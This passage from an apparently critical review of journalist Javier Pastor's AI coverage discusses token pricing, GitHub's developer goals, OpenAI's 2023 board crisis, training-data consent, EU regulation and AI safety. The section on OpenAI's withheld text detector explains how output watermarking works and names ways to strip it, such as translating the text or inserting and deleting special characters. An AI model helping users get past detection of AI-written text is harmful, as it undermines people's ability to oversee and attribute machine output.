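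TypeSafe says that this makes Jev 20 to 200 times faster and 40 to 400 times cheaper than the usual models for such tasks. Pastor attributes both ranges to the company. He also gives the price, $42 per billion input tokens. That is $0.042 per million, less than a third of the promotional price that alarmed DeepSeek's American rivals in early 2025. Output is free because the company considers it too cheap to meter.

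So the advantage in the article's headline rests on TypeSafe's own figures, which Pastor carefully labels as such, but he is less demanding about the comparison with LLMs. Programmers call choosing between fixed options classification, and banks were using software to flag suspicious payments long before ChatGPT. Beating an LLM on speed at this job is not very hard. A bank would want to know whether Jev beats its existing fraud detector and whether Jev's probabilities are reliable. If they are, about 80% of the payments it gives an 80% chance of fraud should turn out to be fraudulent.

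Jev is named after William Stanley Jevons, the English economist who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient use of coal had increased coal consumption. TypeSafe likewise expects people to use more tokens as they get cheaper. Pastor offers one judgement of his own, that this is plausible in an era of AI agents. This view of rising token use is more favourable than the one in his June headline about waste, although both could be true, since cheap tokens are easier to waste.

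In his 2026 articles, Pastor is harder on the people selling AI than on the technology. He doubts Zuckerberg's sincerity and the sanity of CEOs, but he accepts that cheap models are good, that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and that an AI without words could be useful. In 2024 he was also criticising the models, often with good reason. Improvements in the models may explain much of the change.

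### Programmers and jobs

On 31 May 2026 Xataka published Pastor's interview with Mario Rodríguez, the chief product officer of GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. The headline quotes Rodríguez as saying, "We want there to be a billion developers." As in the headline about OpenAI's Dots, the enthusiasm comes from someone with a product to sell.

Rodríguez has made the same case elsewhere. Hiner reports in *GitHub’s path to a billion developers* that the site has 180 million users, with a new one joining every second. At that rate GitHub would need another 26 years to reach a billion. Rodríguez plans to widen the meaning of "developer" to include anyone who describes a program in ordinary language and leaves most of the programming to AI agents. In an interview with Turing Post, he dated the turning point to December 2025, when models became good enough for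 programmers to hand them large pieces of work without constantly correcting them.

Activity on GitHub has grown sharply since then. The site recorded 7.4 billion contributions in September 2026, five times as many as a year earlier, and was preparing to add four million processor cores to cope, according to El Español's *GitHub refuerza Copilot combinando modelos de IA y reforzando su infraestructura* (2026). GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), attributes the record to developers building with agents.

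But a contribution is a change to some code, and an agent can make hundreds of them while building a program that nobody uses. If agents tripled the number of contributions but increased the number of finished programs by only half, GitHub's total would look impressive, but each program would have taken twice as many contributions as before. As with tokenmaxxing, the easiest thing to count is a poor guide to what customers get. Writing code was never the only bottleneck, since someone still has to test a program and find people who want it.

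Rodríguez's billion is also separate from employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, three Stanford researchers, found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, while employment of more experienced people in the same occupations held steady or grew. Employers can produce such a decline just by hiring fewer beginners, so the figure does not mean that 13% of these young workers lost their jobs.

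The two developments could easily happen together. A shopkeeper who gets an agent to build a stock-keeping app would count towards GitHub's billion developers without being paid to program, and the junior programmer who would once have built the app might lose a customer.

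## Evidence from company conduct: OpenAI's board crisis, training data and regulation

When Pastor writes about how AI companies behave, he mostly retells other people's reporting and keeps his own objections short. He criticizes the European Union at greater length because he thinks it is holding its citizens back.

### OpenAI's board crisis and Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman for being "not consistently candid", as Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*. Within four days, the company had two replacement chief executives and nearly all its employees threatened to resign, according to Popular Science's *Actually, never mind, Sam Altman is back as OpenAI’s CEO*. Altman then returned, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board, according to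 Gordon (2023) in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*.

Xataka On did not exist yet, so Pastor's English articles include nothing from that week. He gives his explanation in a June 2024 article, *Ilya Sutskever's New AI Company Has a Clear Goal*. Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist and had helped push Altman out. Pastor writes that, according to rumours, the two men fell out because Altman wanted to release models as soon as possible and Sutskever was more cautious. He offers no other explanation. His colleague Lacort, covering the same company, presents the pursuit of safe AI as the cause of the fight, without attributing this to rumours.

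Pastor was right to hedge. In March 2024 a law firm concluded after a review that the cause was a "loss of trust", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). OpenAI's summary of the review ruled out concerns about safety or the pace of development. But OpenAI had commissioned the review and never published the full text.

A later account makes the rumour more credible. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, about the conflicts that led to the dismissal. Hagey writes that Altman told directors a safety panel had approved three changes to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. If that is correct, "safety" and "trust" were hardly separate explanations, because a board cannot judge whether a company is moving too fast if it cannot believe what the chief executive tells it about safety checks.

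Two weeks before the Sutskever article, Pastor published *Cohere Is Canada's Version of OpenAI for Business*. Its headline describes Cohere, a Canadian AI company, as doing "the exact opposite of Sam Altman", but the contrast in the article is entirely commercial. OpenAI pays for the computers that run its models and charges customers for each token. Cohere's customers run its models on their own infrastructure, so Cohere does not pay for the computing. Cohere also has no consumer chatbot, and it adapts small models to the needs of each business.

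Pastor clearly likes the approach. He reports that Cohere's model cost $2 to $4 per million generated tokens, against $30 to $60 for GPT-4, and that it scored 80.2% in internal tests, against 78.8% for GPT-4. He also warns that Cohere's revenue was still very modest. The article does not discuss Altman's honesty or the events of the previous November.

Pastor writes about OpenAI's legal structure in the same businesslike way. Fortune (2024), covering Sutskever's company on the same day as Pastor, mentioned an earlier report that Altman wanted to change the structure, which could allow a stock-market listing. Pastor's article leaves this out. His 2025 article on OpenAI's quarrel with Microsoft does discuss the conversion to a for-profit company, but treats it as a matter of funding.

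By August 2026, Pastor was writing about Altman admitting mistakes. In *Me equivoqué en muchas cosas, pero sobre todo en una* (Pastor, 2026), Altman concedes that he expected much faster change after GPT-4 and that companies have adopted AI less than he imagined. He blames the economy's "inertia", a convenient explanation because slow adoption is less embarrassing for a company selling AI than a lack of need for its product would be.

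Pastor portrayed Altman in 2024 as an executive in a hurry, and in 2026 as one who had overestimated how much of a hurry everyone else was in. This reflects a change in Altman's statements at least as much as a change in Pastor's opinion of him. These articles are too few, and rely too much on Altman's own words, to show whether Pastor came to trust him more or less.

### Children's photographs and cloned singers

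Pastor's clearest objection to how developers collect training data is in *AI Models Are Being Trained With Photos of Children* (Xataka On, 5 July 2024). The article concerns LAION-5B, a collection of links to 5.85 billion captioned images, which developers used to train image generators. Hye Jung Han, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, had found 170 photos of Brazilian children in it and then 190 of Australian children. Many came from personal blogs and little-watched YouTube videos. From one entry, Han worked out the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool in Perth.

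Pastor objects to the lack of consent and does not raise the question of payment. Some of the parents had taken precautions to keep the pictures from the public, but according to the headline it "doesn't matter" that they tried. Most of the article relays Human Rights Watch and the American press, though Pastor adds that the finding is "undoubtedly just the tip of the iceberg".

He is probably right about the iceberg, but the article gives no way to measure it. He quotes Han as saying the Australian photos came from a random set of about 5,000 images. If the set had been statistically random, LAION-5B would contain some 220 million photos of Australian children, about 40 for every child in the country. Han was presumably looking where such photos were likely to appear.

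Human Rights Watch (2024) reported in June that LAION, the German nonprofit that manages the collection, had confirmed the Brazilian photos were in it and promised to remove them. LAION also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal photos off the internet. The Australian cases are a good counterexample, because those families had already limited who could see the pictures.

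LAION had a better argument when it disputed that models trained on its data could reproduce personal data verbatim. Human Rights Watch (2024), in its July report on Australia, described such models as notorious for leaking private information. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion, but mostly of images that appeared many times in the training data. A family photo that only a handful of people have viewed is therefore unlikely to be reproduced. The greater danger is that a model that has learned from many real children can produce convincing fakes of other children.

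By September, Human Rights Watch (2024) had confirmed that a new version of LAION's collection no longer included the photos the organization had identified. Models trained on the old version still retained what they had learned from it, as Pastor had warned in July.

YouTube, by contrast, was asking permission before training AI on music. In *YouTube Sees a Future Where AI Will Clone Current Music* (27 June 2024), Pastor relays a Financial Times report that the company was offering Sony, Warner and Universal large sums for the right to train models on particular artists' songs. Only ten artists had agreed to take part in an earlier experiment, Dream Track, which imitated famous voices. YouTube stressed in its announcement that they had all chosen to participate. The new offer also depended on the artists' permission, according to Music Business Worldwide.

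Pastor points out that YouTube wanted to make a single payment instead of paying royalties. This matters to musicians because a singer who accepts a lump sum has to name a price before anyone knows whether the resulting tool will fail or people will use it to make millions of songs, and gets the same amount either way. Pastor does not develop the objection, and he portrays the record companies more as fierce defenders of their property than as victims. One executive told the newspaper that the industry did not want to look like Luddites.

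The article ends with the record labels' lawsuits against Suno and Udio. The labels accused the two start-ups of training on songs without permission and sought up to $150,000 per work. Late in 2025 Universal settled with Udio, and Warner settled with both start-ups. The agreements included licences, so the labels' resistance was partly a negotiation over price.

None of the headlines in Pastor's English listing for April to August 2024 is about the lawsuits that newspapers, authors and picture agencies had brought against AI companies, although The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023. His YouTube article mentions OpenAI's licensing agreements with publishers only for contrast. This is too little evidence to credit him with a general position on copyright.

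### The detector that OpenAI kept back

*OpenAI Has Developed an AI Text Detector That Works Almost Flawlessly*, from 5 August 2024, comes closer to being about secrecy. The detector depends on a watermark. A language model usually has several acceptable choices for its next token, and OpenAI would slightly alter how ChatGPT picks among them.

In a simple version of the technique, a secret key marks half the vocabulary as favoured at each step, and the model outputs a favoured token 60% of the time instead of 50%. A reader wouldn't notice the difference, but 1,000 tokens would include about 600 favoured ones instead of 500, which would almost never happen by chance in ordinary text.

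Pastor describes watermarking as giving ChatGPT a "robotic style" and links it to the peculiar vocabulary that people already recognise in AI writing. This is a misunderstanding, because ChatGPT uses that vocabulary without any watermark, and a good watermark is not noticeable to readers.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for waiting. Anyone determined could remove the watermark, for instance by translating the text or having the model insert a special character between words and then deleting it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), OpenAI also feared that detection would be unfair to people who use ChatGPT because English is not their first language.

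OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to release its ChatGPT text detector. DailyAI's *OpenAI hesitant to release accurate ChatGPT text detector* cites the Wall Street Journal's report that the tool had been ready for a year. In a survey that OpenAI commissioned, people around the world supported a detector by four to one, but nearly a third of ChatGPT's users said one would deter them from using it. Pastor mentions the risk to OpenAI's business without these figures, and does not accuse the company of using its other reasons as an excuse.

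Pastor could have pressed harder on the reasons for the delay. A detector that catches only lazy cheats would still catch many of them. The commercial reason explains the delay better, because a student who knows that only ChatGPT marks its text can use another tool. A rule that applied to every company would remove much of that disadvantage, and the EU's AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated text machine-detectable as far as technically feasible.

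### Europe's rules

Pastor had attacked that law six weeks earlier. In Xataka On's *The EU’s Regulatory Obsession Is Creating a World Where AI Will Advance*, he grants that the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts the largest technology platforms, were well intended, but writes that the consequences "are starting to be terrible".

His evidence is a list of delays. Google's Bard chatbot reached the EU two months late and its Gemini app one month late. Nine months after Microsoft announced Copilot for Windows 11, Europeans still had no official access to it. Apple had just said that it did not expect to offer Apple Intelligence in the EU that year, and Meta had postponed its chatbot.

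Andrés Torrubia, a Spanish AI entrepreneur whom Pastor interviewed, explains why a few months might matter. New technology markets have a short "conquest phase" with a big prize for whoever gets there first, often by exploiting legal grey areas. Young people who try a new tool a year late will start their company a year late, when their idea is already out of date. Torrubia compares European founders to someone who has lost a leg and is glad to walk, but is competing against a rival on steroids.

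Pastor's argument is serious, but most of his evidence concerns laws other than the AI Act, which did not enter into force until August 2024 and so could not have required any of these delays. Apple blamed the DMA, and Meta's trouble was with data protection law, which dates from 2018. Pastor's case against the AI Act itself is a forecast, and even Torrubia says its impact "remains to be seen".

The other critic he cites, Yann LeCun, objected to regulating research and development. LeCun worked for Meta, so he was hardly neutral. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

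Pastor's view of Meta's delay also fits badly with his complaints about companies. Regulators had demanded that Meta stop training its models on Facebook and Instagram posts, and he counts the resulting delay as a loss for Europeans. Nine days later he deplored the use of children's photos against their parents' wishes. Meta planned to use only public posts from adults, but adults post pictures of their children, so the regulators had protected families in a way that their own precautions could not. Brazil's data protection authority also ordered Meta to stop the same practice there on 2 July.

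Pastor could reconcile the two positions by supporting privacy law and opposing the rest, or by objecting only to how the EU implements good ideas. The second is closer to the article, in which Torrubia recalls that the EU's cookie rules were meant to protect people but made browsing the web worse. But Pastor never says which rules he would keep, so his position is inconsistent on the point that matters most to the parents.

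Governments can easily steer a technology early on, when they cannot yet foresee its effects, but by the time they understand those effects, the technology is hard to change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the AI Act handles this dilemma by matching its requirements to the risk and letting companies test products under supervision. It predicts that legal certainty and consumer trust will help European firms. A commentary in *Fortune* (2025) compares AI testing with drug trials and argues that dropping such testing would not remove the real barriers to European technology, just as ending safety checks on Chinese toys would not help Europe export toys.

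Torrubia's point about timing still holds. A firm can benefit from trust only if it survives until customers start to care. Pastor's view that the EU regulates clumsily also has considerable support. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) warns that guidance may arrive long after the technology has moved on, and that a slow, rigid system will widen Europe's gap with the United States and China.

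The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* criticises an EU proposal to loosen the Act by modifying 30 of its articles just months before core provisions were due to apply. Supporters claim legal certainty as one of the Act's main benefits, and last-minute changes of that size remove much of it.

### A "marvellous utopia"

Pastor makes a different complaint in his 2026 headline about digital sovereignty, where he mocks a plan that is mostly about building things. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission (2026) presented a package meant to make Europe a global leader in developing and adopting AI. It includes new laws on chips and on cloud computing and AI, and an open-source strategy, according to Digital Watch's *European Union unveils tech sovereignty plan to boost digital independence*.

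In 2024 Torrubia had asked the EU for "an unfair advantage" over its competitors and complained that what he got held him back. A programme to support European technology is nearer to what he wanted. "Utopia" suggests that Pastor liked the goal but thought it out of reach, which would fit his belief that Europe had fallen far behind, though the headline gives no reasons. That same day he wrote another headline, at Xataka, about France's determination to steal Spain's position as a data-centre power, so he was at least aware that the countries supposed to build this independence together were also competing for the same investment.

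### AI safety

Pastor writes little about catastrophic risk. His listing at Xataka's English edition has 64 headlines from spring and summer 2024, and only the one on Sutskever's company concerns the safety of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Several others cover harms that were already happening, such as deepfakes of celebrities at the Met Gala and a scammer posing as Ferrari's chief executive.

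In a short article, Pastor reports that Sutskever distinguished the "nuclear" safety promised by his company, Safe Superintelligence, from "trust and safety", the industry's term for work such as keeping abusive content off a platform. At a minimum, Sutskever said, a safe superintelligence should not harm humanity on a large scale. Pastor finds this reasonable and says the hard part is achieving it.

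Pastor himself thinks building a superintelligence may be feasible, but he is less sure it can be made safe. That is a worrying combination, yet he does not explain how such a system might cause a disaster or what researchers could do to prevent one. He is more confident that the founders' reputations will attract substantial investment. They raised $1 billion that September.

Among Pastor's headlines from late May and early June 2026, the one about AI improving itself at Anthropic comes closest to the subject. Other writers at Xataka cover the warnings more directly. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its chief scientist suggested that the company might be going too far, which Alejandro Alcolea reported in *OpenAI acaba de lanzar su modelo de frontera* (Alcolea, 2026). When Pastor doesn't cover a safety story, it may therefore be only because a colleague took it.
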